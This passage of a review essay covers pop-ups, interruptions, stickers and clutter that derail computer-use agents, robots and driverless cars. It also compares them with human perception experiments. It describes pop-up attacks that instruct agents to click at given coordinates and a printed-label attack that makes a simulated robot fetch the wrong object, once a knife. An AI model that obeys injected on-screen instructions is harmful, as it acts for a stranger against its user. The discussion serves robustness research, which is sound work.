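| None | 24.21 |
| Stray marks on the screen | 23.31 |
| Subtitle | 22.75 |
| Accidental click | 22.54 |
| No network connection | 22.02 |
| All windows minimised | 20.84 |
| Another application open | 19.25 |
| Screenshot at half resolution | 11.69 |
| Locked screen | 10.48 |
| Pop-up | 10.28 |

The paper gives an average of 18.74% under disturbance, but this includes the undisturbed score. The nine disturbances alone average 18.13%.

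The pop-up, the halved resolution and the locked screen caused most of the drop in performance, but only the pop-up is a single added element. Halving the resolution changes the whole picture. The locked screen requires a password, which is missing from the published prompt for UI-TARS but included in the one for the general-purpose models. The pop-up reduced the number of completed tasks by about 51 out of 369, compared with three for the marks and five for the subtitle.

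Size probably explains part of the contrast. By default, the pop-up measures 960×540 pixels on a 1920×1080 screen, a quarter of its area, and it can cover buttons the agent needs. The marks are 50 small red stars, and the subtitle is one line of text at the bottom of the screen. But covered buttons cannot explain every failure, because in one published example the agent clicked the pop-up even though the button it needed was fully visible.

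The pop-up's text also matters because it includes an instruction to click. The default message is "Install New Extension", followed by an instruction to click at the pop-up's own position "to Continue", and an "OK" button. The subtitle, "Choose a Song to Play", is also worded as an instruction, but it gives the agent nothing to click. The pop-up therefore tests both whether a large window disturbs the agent's reading of the screen and whether the agent follows a stranger's instructions. The second is close to prompt injection, even though this pop-up imitates an everyday nuisance rather than an attack. Sun and colleagues tried two other messages, but both also included an instruction to click. A blank window of the same size would have separated the two effects.

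In *Attacking Vision-Language Computer Agents via Pop-ups*, the source of the pop-up's design, Zhang, Yu and Yang (2024) tested different wordings on an agent based on GPT-4 Turbo. Without pop-ups, the agent completed 9 of 50 easy OSWorld tasks. When the pop-up gave its exact coordinates and told the agent to click there, the agent did so in 93.3% of the steps where it appeared and completed one task. When the text said only "Please click here", the rate fell to 11.3% and the agent completed seven tasks. The windows still appeared, so most of the damage came from the coordinates. With a third version that gave random coordinates, the agent clicked the pop-up only 11.8% of the time but still completed just one task, presumably because it clicked the coordinates it was given.

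If UI-TARS-1.5-7B behaves the same way, most of its performance loss in AgentHijack comes from following the pop-up's instruction. But nobody has run that comparison on UI-TARS, and the pop-ups shown to GPT-4 Turbo had a more deceptive headline, which summarised the user's task.

AgentHijack's pop-up also differs from a real window because the published procedure draws it onto the screenshot that the agent receives and includes no way to remove it. If it works as described, an agent that sensibly tries to close the pop-up will see it again in the next screenshot. Some tasks may therefore have failed because the agent wasted steps trying to close it, in runs limited to 10 or 15 steps (the paper gives both figures).

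Pop-ups affected some agents more than others. The older UI-TARS-7B-DPO's task completion rate fell from 16.2% to 13.1%, so it completed more tasks than its successor when pop-ups appeared. The larger UI-TARS-72B-DPO fell from 22.4% to 15.5%. Among the general-purpose models, Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 8.1% to 5.2% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 4.2% to 1.4%, but both completed so few tasks without pop-ups that their rates could not fall much.

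### Interruptions that an agent can clear

Zhou, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *ENVS*, built OSWorld-Noisy, a gentler and more realistic test. Its interruptions are real desktop events that imitate a second person using the same computer, such as a notification, an update dialog, a text editor opening in front of the agent's window, or another window partly covering it. An interruption may not send keystrokes or clicks to a window it did not open or touch files that the final check depends on, and the agent must be able to clear it in a few ordinary actions. Each task has one interruption, at the same point for every agent.

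UI-TARS-1.5-7B completed 22.7% of 300 tasks without interruptions and 20.3% with them, a difference of seven tasks. The interruptions reduced the agent's successes by about a tenth, compared with more than half for AgentHijack's pop-up.

Some of that difference comes from the scoring. Zhou and colleagues gave the agent eight tries at each task and counted the task as a success if any try worked. This scoring understates the damage, whereas the extra tries in the cat study exaggerated it. If an interruption cut the chance of success on one try from 40% to 20%, the chance of at least one success in eight independent tries would fall only from 98% to 83%. The effect on a single try, which is what a user would usually get, could therefore be much larger than the published drop in success.

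Other differences probably matter. These interruptions happen once instead of staying on the screen, many do not ask the agent to do anything, and the agent can always dismiss them. The two studies also used different task sets and sampling settings, so they cannot show how much each difference contributes.

### Closing the window and losing the task

Phones interrupt their users even more than desktops do. *AndroidReality* (Liu, Da and colleagues, 2026) uses the 116 phone tasks in AndroidWorld and pairs each with one of 24 disturbances. Some change the display, such as by enlarging the text or rotating the screen. Others delay or drop the agent's actions. The rest insert an unexpected screen, such as an advertisement, a permission request, a rating prompt or a message notification.

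The paper reports that eight open agents lost 13 to 36 percentage points. The six agents from the GUI-Owl family, which the researchers ran both with and without disturbances, lost 13 to 25. UI-TARS-1.5-7B lost 36, but its undisturbed score comes from its developers' report, so that loss could partly reflect differences in how the two teams ran the test.

Unexpected screens affected some agents far more than others. On tasks with these interruptions, GUI-Owl-1.5-8B's success rate fell from 61.4% to 35.2%, while GUI-Owl-1.5-4B's fell only from 31.8% to 29.5%, a difference of about one task. Message notifications seemed especially harmful, with average success across six agents falling from 73% to 13%. But those percentages are consistent with a test of only five tasks, and the researchers counted runs that crashed or did not take place as failures.

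GUI-Owl-32B recorded and saved an audio clip without trouble when nothing interrupted it. In another run, a security warning appeared, and the agent tapped through to the phone's security settings, kept navigating there and never returned to the recording.

Some agents failed even after closing the interruption correctly. They returned to the wrong part of the task, started over or announced that they had finished. Liu and colleagues call this goal memory drift. They found it by reading failed runs and report that it happened in a "non-trivial fraction" of cases, but they give no number.

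The user's instruction normally stays in the model's input throughout the run, so the agent may be losing track of its progress rather than forgetting the request, despite what the name suggests. The agents in this test saw only the latest screenshot and a record of their past actions. Once an interruption had replaced the screen they were working on, they had to work out their progress from the record. An agent that counts closing a window as a step of the task may think it is one step further along than it is.

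Chance could also account for some of these cases, because the researchers ran each task only once with the interruption and once without.

None of these benchmarks includes a leading computer-use model from late 2026. The general-purpose models in AgentHijack are at least a generation old, and most of the others are small open models, so the published failure rates tell us little about the best current agents. Better agents will complete more tasks, but they may not lose a smaller share of them to interruptions, and the results within one family are not encouraging. GUI-Owl-1.5-32B had the highest undisturbed score of the GUI-Owl agents, 67.7%, but also lost the most points when interrupted, 24.6. That is 36% of its undisturbed score, compared with 46% for the smallest model in the family and 24% for the older GUI-Owl-7B.

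### How the risk grows with the length of a run

Even a rare problem matters if an agent takes enough steps. Suppose that an interruption occurs at 2% of steps and that half of those interruptions derail the run. The chance of derailment at each step is then 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. If the agent makes no other mistakes, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

This assumes that a derailed run is lost. If the agent can notice the problem and get back on track, its chance of completing n steps becomes

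(1 − pq(1 − r))ⁿ

where p is the chance of an interruption at each step, q is the chance that it derails the agent, and r is the chance of recovery. With p = 0.02 and q = 0.5, the results are:

| Recoveries per 100 derailments | Success over 100 steps | Success over 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 50 | 61% | 8% |
| 80 | 82% | 37% |
| 95 | 95% | 78% |

An agent that recovers from four in five derailments can work five times as long as one that never recovers, with the same chance of success. Recovering from half of the derailments has the same effect as halving the number of interruptions or the share that derail the agent, because the formula multiplies the three terms.

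A value of 0.5 for q is high but not absurd. GUI-Owl-1.5-8B lost 43% of its successes when one unexpected screen appeared in each task, although GUI-Owl-1.5-4B lost only 7%. There is no good evidence for the value of p. q should also include cases where the agent closes the pop-up but then loses track of its goal. If an agent correctly closes 90% of pop-ups but loses track of its goal after 10% of those closures, it fails on 10% + 9% = 19% of pop-ups, nearly twice the rate that a test of closing pop-ups would show.

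The formula also treats interruptions as independent, which real ones are not. A run that stays in one application may meet the same pop-up repeatedly. Suppose that half of all applications have a pop-up that always derails this agent, and the other half have one that never does. On average, half of interruptions still derail it, but its success rate over 100 steps is 100% in the harmless applications and 0.98¹⁰⁰, or 13%, in the others. The average is then 57% instead of 37%. The user's experience also differs, because the agent is dependable in some applications and nearly useless in others, where trying again will rarely help.

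Other kinds of dependence make long runs worse than the formula predicts. In *PrecogUI*, Kang, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) added up to six disturbances to a run, and ordinary agents' success rate fell from nearly 100% with none to below 20% with six. On average, that drop is equivalent to each disturbance causing failure in about a quarter of the runs that had not yet failed. Later disturbances did more damage. One disturbance in the first five steps lowered UI-TARS's success rate by 3.0 points, while one after step 20 lowered it by 16.4.

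An agent further into a task has more progress to lose and a longer record to interpret, so a late interruption may well be harder to recover from. But only long tasks have more than 20 steps, and such tasks may be harder to resume at any point. Interrupting the same long tasks both early and late would separate the two explanations.

### Training on disturbed screens

The obvious remedy is to let agents practise with interruptions. Sun and colleagues retrained UI-TARS-1.5-7B by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries a task several times and training makes the actions from successful tries more likely. They gave it four tries at each task, with random visual disturbances. A successful try earned a reward of 1 and a failed one 0, with a penalty for badly formatted output. The method then compares each try with the others in its group:

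advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

If one of four tries succeeds, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The successful try gets an advantage of about 1.7, and the three failures get about −0.6 each. If all four fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. To avoid this, the researchers stored earlier successes and added one to any group that had none.

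They also added a second model, called an onlooker, that compares the screenshots from before and after each action and writes a one-sentence summary of what changed. The summary goes into the agent's record. If a stray click opens the Help menu, the agent can learn from the summary that the menu opened unexpectedly. The onlooker also checks for a locked screen or a missing network connection before the run begins.

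With both changes, success under pop-ups rose from 10.28% to 21.51%, and success without disturbances rose from 24.21% to 27.80%. The loss from pop-ups shrank from 13.9 percentage points to 6.3. But the 128 training tasks came from AgentHijack itself, and the paper does not mention removing them from the test, so some of the improvement could come from practice on the same tasks with the same style of pop-up. Success on locked screens rose from 10.48% to 20.15% because the onlooker reports the problem and the agent then starts work on a repaired computer.

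Zhou and colleagues provide a cleaner test of disturbed training, because they trained agents with and without interruptions and tested all of them both ways. They also kept the 24 kinds of interruption in the test out of training. They compared two training methods. One, called ARPO, is a form of reinforcement learning like the one above. The other, ENVS, first searches for successful runs by trying several different actions from the same screen, then trains the model to imitate only the runs that passed the final check. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed in at least one of eight tries:

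| Training | Tested without interruptions | Tested with interruptions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 22.7 | 20.3 |
| ARPO, no interruptions | 26.7 | 23.7 |
| ARPO, with interruptions | 22.3 | 21.7 |
| ENVS, no interruptions | 30.3 | 28.3 |
| ENVS, with interruptions | 29.0 | 29.0 |

ENVS helped a good deal, but the interruptions in its training added almost nothing. With them, the agent completed two more tasks out of 300 on the disturbed test and four fewer on the undisturbed one. Most of the improvement from ENVS on the disturbed test came on the 86 tasks used in training, where the success rate rose from 66.3% to 88.4%. On the other 214 tasks, it rose from 1.9% to 5.1%.

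With ARPO, training on interruptions made the agent worse than training without them. The arithmetic of group comparison suggests a reason. A group of G tries teaches the model something only if it contains both a success and a failure, which happens with probability

1 − (1 − s)ᴳ − sᴳ

where s is the chance of success on one try. With four tries and s = 10%, this is 34%. If interruptions halve s to 5%, it falls to 19%, so the model would learn from far fewer groups. Stored successes can make up for some of this, but not for the lost variety.

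Training with interruptions may also help a model refuse requests that it should decline. On a test of this, the original model scored 14.8%, ENVS without interruptions 1.9% and ENVS with interruptions 16.7%. Those percentages fit a test of 54 questions, so the two ENVS scores would correspond to one question and nine.

### Checking the screen and the goal

Agents can also check their own progress without retraining. Liu and colleagues had GUI-Owl-7B answer four questions before each action: whether it was repeating something that had already failed, whether its last action had worked, whether anything unrelated to the task was in the way, and whether the current screen was still part of the task. If it found a problem, the same model received a narrower instruction, such as to close the interruption without using anything in it or to return to the right app. It then resumed the original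 task.

The last question directly addresses goal loss. An agent that only checks for pop-ups would find nothing wrong after closing one, even if it had ended up on the home screen with the task half finished.

With these checks, the number of failed tasks fell from 60 to 50 out of 116 with disturbances and from 44 to 35 without them. The researchers take the second result as a sign that disturbances expose weaknesses that agents have anyway. That seems right, but it also means that the checks did little for robustness itself, since disturbances caused 16 extra failures without the checks and 15 with them. The experiment used one agent and apparently one run per condition, so it cannot show whether the goal check helped more than the other three. The checks also make the agent slower and more expensive because they require an extra call to the model at every step.

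PrecogUI, the system that Kang and colleagues built, tries to anticipate trouble as well as detect it. It keeps a memory of past interruptions and of the actions that resolved them. To find a match, it compares the arrangement of buttons and boxes on the current screen with each stored one:

similarity = 2 × matched elements / (elements on the current screen + elements on the stored screen)

If the current screen has 10 elements, the stored screen has 12, and 9 of them match in position, the similarity is 18/22, or 0.82. A separate model predicts the layout each possible action would produce. If the prediction contains a large box covering several buttons, the system treats it as a likely pop-up and prefers a different action. After acting, the system checks whether the screen changed as expected and goes back if it didn't.

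Kang and colleagues tested PrecogUI on phone tasks of 14 to 37 steps. Its success rate under disturbance rose from 41.5% to 52.1% with the memory, to 61.8% when the prediction was added, and to 68.4% when the final checks were added too. The best competing agent scored 46.0%. When agents received only the overall goal instead of detailed instructions, PrecogUI scored 41.6% and the best competitor 19.5%. The layout predictor was trained partly on data from the same benchmark, which may have given PrecogUI an advantage on familiar kinds of disturbance.

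The table compares the four remedies by how many percentage points each agent lost to disturbances. The studies used different tasks and disturbances, so only the change within each row is informative.

| Remedy | Loss before | Loss after |
|---|---|---|
| Disturbed training and an onlooker, tested on pop-ups (Sun and colleagues) | 13.9 | 6.3 |
| Imitating successful runs with interruptions (Zhou and colleagues) | 2.4 | 0.0 |
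| Four checks before each action (Liu and colleagues) | 13.8 | 12.9 |
| Memory, prediction and going back (Kang and colleagues) | 29.4 | 10.8 |

The largest reductions come from systems that combine several changes and had some exposure to the disturbances used in the test. Going back also can't undo every mistake, since an agent can leave a settings page it opened by accident but cannot unsend an email.

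All of these remedies have the same problem as the models that learned to ignore writing in photographs. The windows the researchers added were never part of the task, so an agent can score well on the benchmarks by closing every window that appears. On a real computer, an unexpected window may be a prompt to save the user's work.

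## An out-of-place object or label in front of a robot or driverless car

A computer agent can usually close a menu it opened by mistake, but a mistake by a robot or driverless car has physical effects before it can be corrected. By then, the robot has moved the wrong object, or the car has stopped at a junction and is blocking traffic.

In *Not What You Asked For*, Iranmanesh and Liu (2026) tested whether a printed word could make a household robot fetch the wrong object. They ran HomeRobot, an existing robot program, in Habitat, a simulator of furnished homes. In each task, the robot has to find a named object, pick it up, carry it to another place and put it down. The researchers put a sticker with the object's name on a surface along the robot's expected route, closer to the start than the real object, so a robot sent to fetch a cup would come across the word "cup" first.

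Iranmanesh and Liu say HomeRobot's own detector is not vulnerable to written words, so they added CLIP, which can mistake a written name for the thing it names, to represent other robots that use similar models. The detector still finds each object and its position, but CLIP compares a cropped picture of each one with the name of the target. If the best match scores above 0.28, CLIP's choice replaces the detector's label. In runs without stickers, the real target scored between 0.28 and 0.30, and other objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25. A sticker with the target's name scores about as high as the target, so no threshold can separate the two.

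Without the stickers, HomeRobot completed only 10 of 1,199 tasks, and in another 49 it failed only when putting the object down. Iranmanesh and Liu tested the stickers on these 59 tasks, because they could not have attributed failures in the rest to the stickers. The robot picked up the wrong object in 40 of the 59 tasks (67.8%). In 7 of those 40, it also delivered the wrong object. In the other 33, it carried the wrong object to the destination but failed to put it down, as it had with the right one.

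In 37 of the 40 cases, the robot picked up the sticker itself. In the other three it took a knife, because the cropped picture of the knife included a partly hidden sticker behind it. These three cases are the most worrying, since a person could ask for something harmless and be handed a knife. The other 37 may be less realistic, because the simulator lets the robot pick up anything close enough without modelling contact, and a real gripper might not be able to lift a flat sticker off a table. The study also has no blank sticker for comparison.

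The wrong label lasts because HomeRobot stores what it sees in a three-dimensional map of the home, divided into 5-centimetre cubes. Once CLIP has labelled the sticker as the target, the program that plans the robot's movements reads that label from the map. In several runs, the robot saw the sticker, explored for a few more seconds and then came back to pick it up without checking the label again.

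### One extra object on the table

Many newer robots have no separate map or planner. A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, and directly outputs the movements of the robot's arm. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested ten of these models on simulated tabletop tasks and changed one aspect of the scene at a time. The table shows the percentage of tasks that four of the models completed, and the average for all ten:

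| Model | No change | Camera moved | Different starting position | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 70.4 |
| π0-FAST | 85.5 | 66.4 | 24.8 | 70.3 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 34.3 |
| Average of ten models | 90.6 | 28.5 | 30.5 | 60.9 |

Changing the objects lowered the models' success rates by 30 percentage points on average, about half as much as moving the camera or changing the arm's starting position. That figure overstates the effect of an added object, because the last column also includes tasks in which the target itself had moved. When Fei and colleagues separated the two, added objects alone barely lowered the success rates of five models, including π0 and UniVLA. The comparison with camera and starting-position changes depends on how large each change was, and some tests moved the camera as far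 as 75 degrees around the scene.

Some of this robustness may come from memorising where to reach. A model that has done this will ignore a new object, but it will also fail when the target moves. When the researchers changed an instruction from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up another item in the same scene, the models usually still picked up the soup. On one group of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT did about as well without an instruction as with one.

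Newer models do not all have the same weaknesses. In *RoboSeed* (2026), the model ABot-M0 completed 79.1% of the LIBERO-Plus tasks with changed objects, 65.7% with a moved camera and 60.8% with a different starting position. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) was weakest with changed objects, scoring 58.4%, compared with 60.9% with a moved camera and 96.2% with a different starting position. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) scored 67.3% with changed objects but only 9.8% with a moved camera.

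Trials on real robots also suggest that one extra object is usually a minor problem. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) used generated video to predict that adding a single plush toy to a robot's workspace would hurt its performance less than putting a coloured cloth on the table, and that asking for an unfamiliar object would hurt it most. Trials with the real robot produced much the same order. The study did not test a change of camera.

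In *Predictive Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025) ran more than 500 trials with two robot controllers that each succeeded about 65% of the time in normal conditions. One was fairly robust to added objects, such as a laptop or a bin, and to a person standing near the table. However, the robot's operator had marked the object to grasp in the image, so the controller did not have to work out which object the instruction meant. Changing the table's height by a few centimetres cut the same controller's success rate to about 10%.

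### Taking the wrong object

Many vision-language-action models fail when they have to choose between objects. In *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025) trained several of these models on a real robot arm, using scenes with only one object. The models succeeded at least 80% of the time when the target was alone on the table, but less than 10% of the time when up to seven other objects were present.

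A robot that ignored the instruction and grasped one of eight objects at random would succeed 12.5% of the time, so the models may hardly have been using the instruction. The one-object scenes had hidden this weakness, which appeared when more objects were added. In another test that supports this explanation, the researchers put one object on the table and asked for a different one. Three of the models often picked up the object anyway, in many combinations more than 75% of the time.

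Other studies found smaller but still substantial losses:

- Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025), in *Distracted Robot*, added 1 to 12 household objects to simulated scenes. Success fell from 71% to 47% for π0 and from 59% to 24% for SpatialVLA. It stopped falling after about five objects.
- In *Toward Embodiment Equivariant Vision-Language-Action Policy* (2025), π0 succeeded in 26 of 30 real pick-and-place trials without distractors and 11 of 30 with them.
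- Guru, Argus and colleagues (2026), in *MolmoSpaces-CommonSense*, found that five or more nearby distractors cut the success of all five models by over half in simulated homes. Reaching for the wrong object accounted for almost all of the drop in a sample of 200 scenes.

Most of these scenes contain several extra objects, so the results are weak evidence of how often a single one causes failure. Rasouli and colleagues saw a real robot confuse the target with a distractor when only one distractor was present, but they don't report how often this happened.

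An extra object can also physically get in the way. In Rasouli and colleagues' simulation, π0 touched a distractor in 84% of scenes and completed 9% of tasks without touching one. Better recognition alone would not fix this, because the arm also needs a path around the object.

Training with distractors raised a real robot's success rate from 47% to 65%, but it also roughly doubled the number of demonstrations, which could explain some of the gain. Vo and colleagues instead used a separate vision-language model to find the requested object and hide the others from the robot's controller. Success stayed around 80% with seven distractors, and tasks took only about 13% longer with the fastest version. However, the hidden objects are still on the table, so the robot may knock them over.

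### A traffic cone on the bonnet

In July 2023, activists in San Francisco found they could stop a driverless car by putting a traffic cone on its bonnet. Fortune (2023) reported that the group, Safe Street Rebel, had posted instructions on TikTok for what became known as the "Week of Cone". The group objected to the cars blocking buses and emergency vehicles, and California's regulator was then considering whether to let Waymo and Cruise expand their services. A Mission Local (2023) reporter joined the activists one Saturday night, when their third and last target was a Cruise car. KQED, a local public broadcaster, reported that one car's side lights began to flash orange and the car stayed where it was. The activists expected it to remain there until someone removed the cone.

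The software could have misread the scene, for instance by placing the cone on the road ahead or treating it as a sign that the lane was closed. It could also have correctly detected an obstruction on the car and stopped because its designers chose that response. The news reports do not establish which happened. Waymo told The Drive that the activists misunderstood how the cars work, and called the protest vandalism (*Grumpy Locals Are Sabotaging Cruise and Waymo Robotaxis With Traffic Cones*).

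The Truth About Cars' *SF Residents Disable Autonomous Vehicles With Traffic Cones* reports that the activists explain in their videos that any relatively large object on the bonnet will stop the car. If so, the cone's meaning as a road sign is probably not what causes the stop. That makes it more likely that the car is designed to stop when something obstructs it, although it could also mistake a box on its bonnet for a box on the road. The companies could check by placing a cone and a plain box on a car and looking in its records for where the software located each.

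If the software misreads the scene, engineers need to improve its perception, perhaps by training it on pictures of objects on the bonnet. If the stop is deliberate, better perception would only make the car more certain that it should stop. The company would need a different response, such as having the car move slowly to the kerb when its other sensors have a clear view, or sending someone quickly to remove the cone.

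If the car stopped deliberately, the cone would also fall outside the usual definition of an incongruous element, because it changes the right answer. A car with a loose object on its bonnet should not drive off as normal, so the car may have read the scene correctly even though the cone ended its journey.

### More sensors and more frames

An image classifier gets a single picture, but a robot or car receives a stream of them, often from several sensors. A second camera can help a lot. OpenVLA-OFT normally uses an outside camera beside the table and another on the robot's wrist. When Fei and colleagues moved the outside camera, the model completed 59.7% of tasks, compared with 16.8% for a version without the wrist camera. Three models that also used a wrist camera still completed 43% to 67% of tasks when the outside camera's picture was black.

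Two cameras would both pick up the word on a sticker, though. A second sensor helps most when it is prone to different errors from the first. HomeRobot had a depth camera, which might have shown that the supposed cup was flat, but its software used depth to locate objects and not to check what they were.

The rule for combining sensors also matters. Suppose that each sensor on a car misses 1% of real obstacles and reports a nonexistent one 1% of the time, and that their errors are independent. The results would be:

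| Rule for stopping | Misses a real obstacle | Stops for nothing |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor reports an obstacle | 1% | 1% |
| Either of two sensors does | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Both of two sensors do | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| At least two of three sensors do | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two sensors, the designer has to choose between reducing missed obstacles and reducing false stops. Stopping when either sensor reports an obstacle is the cautious choice for a car, but then misleading one sensor is enough to stop it. A third sensor reduces both errors, unless one object misleads several sensors at once.

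Extra views can do harm if a single mistake has a lasting effect. Suppose CLIP has a 2% chance of mislabelling an object in each of 50 independent views. If even one wrong label would stay in the robot's map permanently, the chance of a lasting error is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64%. Iranmanesh and Liu suggest adding a label to the map only after the robot has confirmed it from several angles or distances. They also suggest distrusting any picture that contains printed text, and running CLIP again just before the robot grasps an object.

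They have not tested these fixes. Running CLIP again may not help much, because the sticker was still in view when the robot picked it up, and the same model would probably make the same mistake. Checking from several angles looks more promising. In the 19 tasks where the attack failed, the sticker never scored above the threshold, which the researchers attribute to poor viewing angles or objects in the way. But a sticker that stays clearly visible along the whole route could still pass this check.

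Comparing successive frames could also help a moving car locate a cone. A cone on the road gets closer as the car approaches, while one on the bonnet stays at the same distance. This doesn't work once the car has stopped, but a sensor that measures distance could still place the cone on the bonnet.

### When stopping does the damage

Robots and cars can also stop when they are unsure, which is useful if standing still is safe and the problem will pass or someone can deal with it. A household robot that cannot tell which object its owner wants can wait and ask, but its model has to recognise when to stop. When the requested object was missing in Vo and colleagues' tests, π0.5 correctly left the other object alone in at most about 40% of trials, and the other standard models did so in 10% to 15%. Adding the separate vision-language model raised the rate to about 95%.

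A stopped car can itself be a hazard on the road, and a cone on its bonnet can keep it there longer than a pedestrian in front of it, who will walk away. An earlier report by Fortune (2023) quotes a post about six Cruise cars that stood at a San Francisco junction for 20 minutes, two of them on the wrong side of the road, and brought traffic to a standstill. The post does not include the cause, so it is not evidence of a failure caused by one object. It does show how much several stopped cars can disrupt traffic, and cars that run the same software may well stop for the same reason.

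Making cars less willing to stop has its own dangers. The Drive reports that Cruise cars had hit downed power lines and tried to drive over fire hoses during an emergency. In simple terms, stopping is better than continuing when

p × H > S

where p is the chance that continuing causes an accident, H is the harm the accident would do, and S is the harm done by stopping. If an accident would be 1,000 times as bad as a short stop on a quiet street, the car should stop whenever p is above 0.1%. If stopping would block an ambulance and is therefore 100 times as bad as the quiet stop, p has to be above 10%. The same object on the bonnet can call for an immediate stop in one place and a slow move to the kerb in another.

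## How people handle the same kinds of intrusion

Psychologists have tested people since the 1970s on intrusions similar to those that disrupt models, and people do make some of the same mistakes, mostly when they see a picture for a fraction of a second or are busy with something else. Researchers who add a stray object or sentence to a model's input usually assume that a person would cope with it. Rosenfeld and colleagues write that people can be expected to recognise an object out of context, though it takes longer, and cite a 1972 experiment by the psychologist Irving Biederman, but they did not test anyone on their own pictures. Rajeev and colleagues likewise assume that people ignore phrases such as the cat fact.

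### An odd object in a brief glimpse

Biederman cut photographs into six equal sections and shuffled them. According to the summary in *Recognizing and localizing features in brief picture presentations* (Antes, 1977), people then had more trouble identifying objects and took longer to find them. This is a poor match for the elephant experiment because shuffling disturbs the whole picture.

A later experiment is a much closer parallel. Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, showed 96 students 247 line drawings of places such as streets and kitchens. Before each drawing, the student read the name of an object, such as "fire hydrant". The drawing appeared for 150 milliseconds, too short for the eyes to move to a second spot. A dot then marked one position, and the student said whether the named object had been there. In most of the drawings, one object was unlikely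 in that setting, in the wrong position, the wrong size, floating in the air or partly see-through. One street scene had an enormous floating sofa.

Students in a study by Biederman and colleagues missed 45.0% of the objects that were wrong in some way and 24.9% of normal ones. But an odd object made no difference, on average, to how well they detected the drawing's other objects, which the researchers call "innocent bystanders".

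The size of the effect depended on what was wrong. To compare the cases, the researchers used a measure that allows for false alarms, when a student reports an object that was not there:

d′ = z(share of present objects detected) − z(share of false alarms)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve, and a d′ of 0 means guessing. The d′ was 1.70 for normal objects but only 0.61 for objects of the wrong size. It was 1.42 for objects that were unlikely in the setting, like an elephant in a living room, so this kind of oddity lowered d′ fairly little.

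The result for bystanders rules out a large average effect but not a rare one. If an odd object made everyone miss a neighbour in one scene out of 20, the share of missed neighbours would rise only from about 25% to 29%. The comparison relied on 42 normal drawings of varying difficulty, so a difference that small could easily go undetected. Remote effects were also uncommon in the detectors, at least under the looser scoring thresholds. People may therefore be less prone to them than detectors, but the two experiments are too different to show by how much.

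Other work supports the idea that neighbouring objects matter little. *The identification of objects in scenes* (Boyce, 1990) describes earlier experiments by Boyce, Pollatsek and Rayner that used the same 150-millisecond task. Each drawing showed five objects on a background. People identified the target object more accurately when the background suited it, but whether the other objects suited it made no difference. An unsuitable background was no worse than a meaningless one, so a suitable background seems to help people more than an unsuitable one misleads them. When Zlotnikov and colleagues replaced backgrounds, they found that detectors depend on them too.

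Boyce found that the background still affected people when they had longer to look, this time by changing how quickly they named the object. The delay was small even in Biederman and colleagues' brief-glimpse experiment. Students took about a second to answer, and correctly detecting an odd object took them 31 milliseconds longer than detecting a normal one.

### Colours and shapes in the wrong combination

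People also make errors that resemble feature interference. In 1982 Anne Treisman and Hilary Schmidt reported that people who see several coloured shapes for an instant sometimes combine the colour of one with the shape of another, an error called an illusory conjunction. In an example from *Illusory conjunctions and the cerebral hemispheres*, people who briefly see blue As and red Bs quite often report a blue B or a red A. They are less likely to report a green A. This suggests that they aren't just guessing, because a guesser would name absent colours too.

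According to a project summary on Grantome, a database of research grants, people combine features incorrectly in up to 30% of trials in some laboratory conditions. In everyday life, they seem to make almost no such errors.

Treisman's explanation is that the brain first registers features such as colour and shape separately, then needs attention to combine them. Working out which features belong to which object is known as the binding problem, and Rosenfeld and colleagues see their detectors' errors as a version of it. The cat that YOLOv3 labelled as a zebra is similar, because pixels that did not belong to the cat affected its label.

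The errors are better established than the role of attention in causing them. In Treisman and Schmidt's experiments, wrong combinations outnumbered misperceived features only when people's attention was overloaded. But *Illusory conjunctions* notes that the overloaded condition also differed in how long the display lasted, how sure people were of where to look and how soon they answered, any of which could have contributed to the result.

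### Missing a gorilla

An odd object can also have too little effect on people. In *Gorillas in our midst*, Simons and Chabris (1999) showed observers a 75-second video of two basketball teams, one in white shirts and one in black, and asked them to count one team's passes. After about 45 seconds, either a woman with an open umbrella or a person in a gorilla suit walked through the players and was visible for five seconds. Of the 192 observers in the analysis, 46% did not notice this person.

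This is called inattentional blindness, and it depends on how busy people are and what they are looking for. When observers counted all passes together, 64% noticed the intruder, compared with 45% when they had to keep separate counts of bounced and thrown passes. The gorilla was black, and 58% of those following the black team saw it, compared with 27% of those following the white team. In an earlier study with the umbrella woman, people who had nothing to count always noticed her.

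Ignoring the gorilla is right if the only aim is to count passes, and a model that ignored irrelevant sentences in the same way would do well on the maths tests. But ignoring an unexpected object is dangerous when the object matters. Simons and Chabris mention a flight-simulator study in which some pilots, using a display projected onto the windscreen, tried to land without noticing another plane blocking their path.

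The gorilla experiment doesn't show how well viewers resisted distraction, because every version of the video included an intruder. Viewers who noticed the intruder counted only slightly less accurately than the others (the average correlation between noticing and miscounting was 0.15). But the researchers had excluded nine people who lost count, and anyone the gorilla seriously distracted could have been among them.

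Knowing about one kind of surprise doesn't prepare people for others. In *But Did You See the Gorilla?*, Simons describes a 2010 sequel in which viewers watched for the gorilla and overlooked other unexpected events. Some models trained on distractors may have a similar limitation, since researchers often tested them on the kinds they had seen in training.

### Do people notice their confusion and look again?

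Tsotsos, one of the researchers behind the elephant experiment, thinks people's advantage comes from what they do after the first glimpse. Quanta Magazine gives the example of someone who briefly sees a circle and a square, one red and one blue, and then has to name the square's colour. The person may well mix up the colours, but will probably realise this and ask for another look, this time knowing to attend only to the square's colour.

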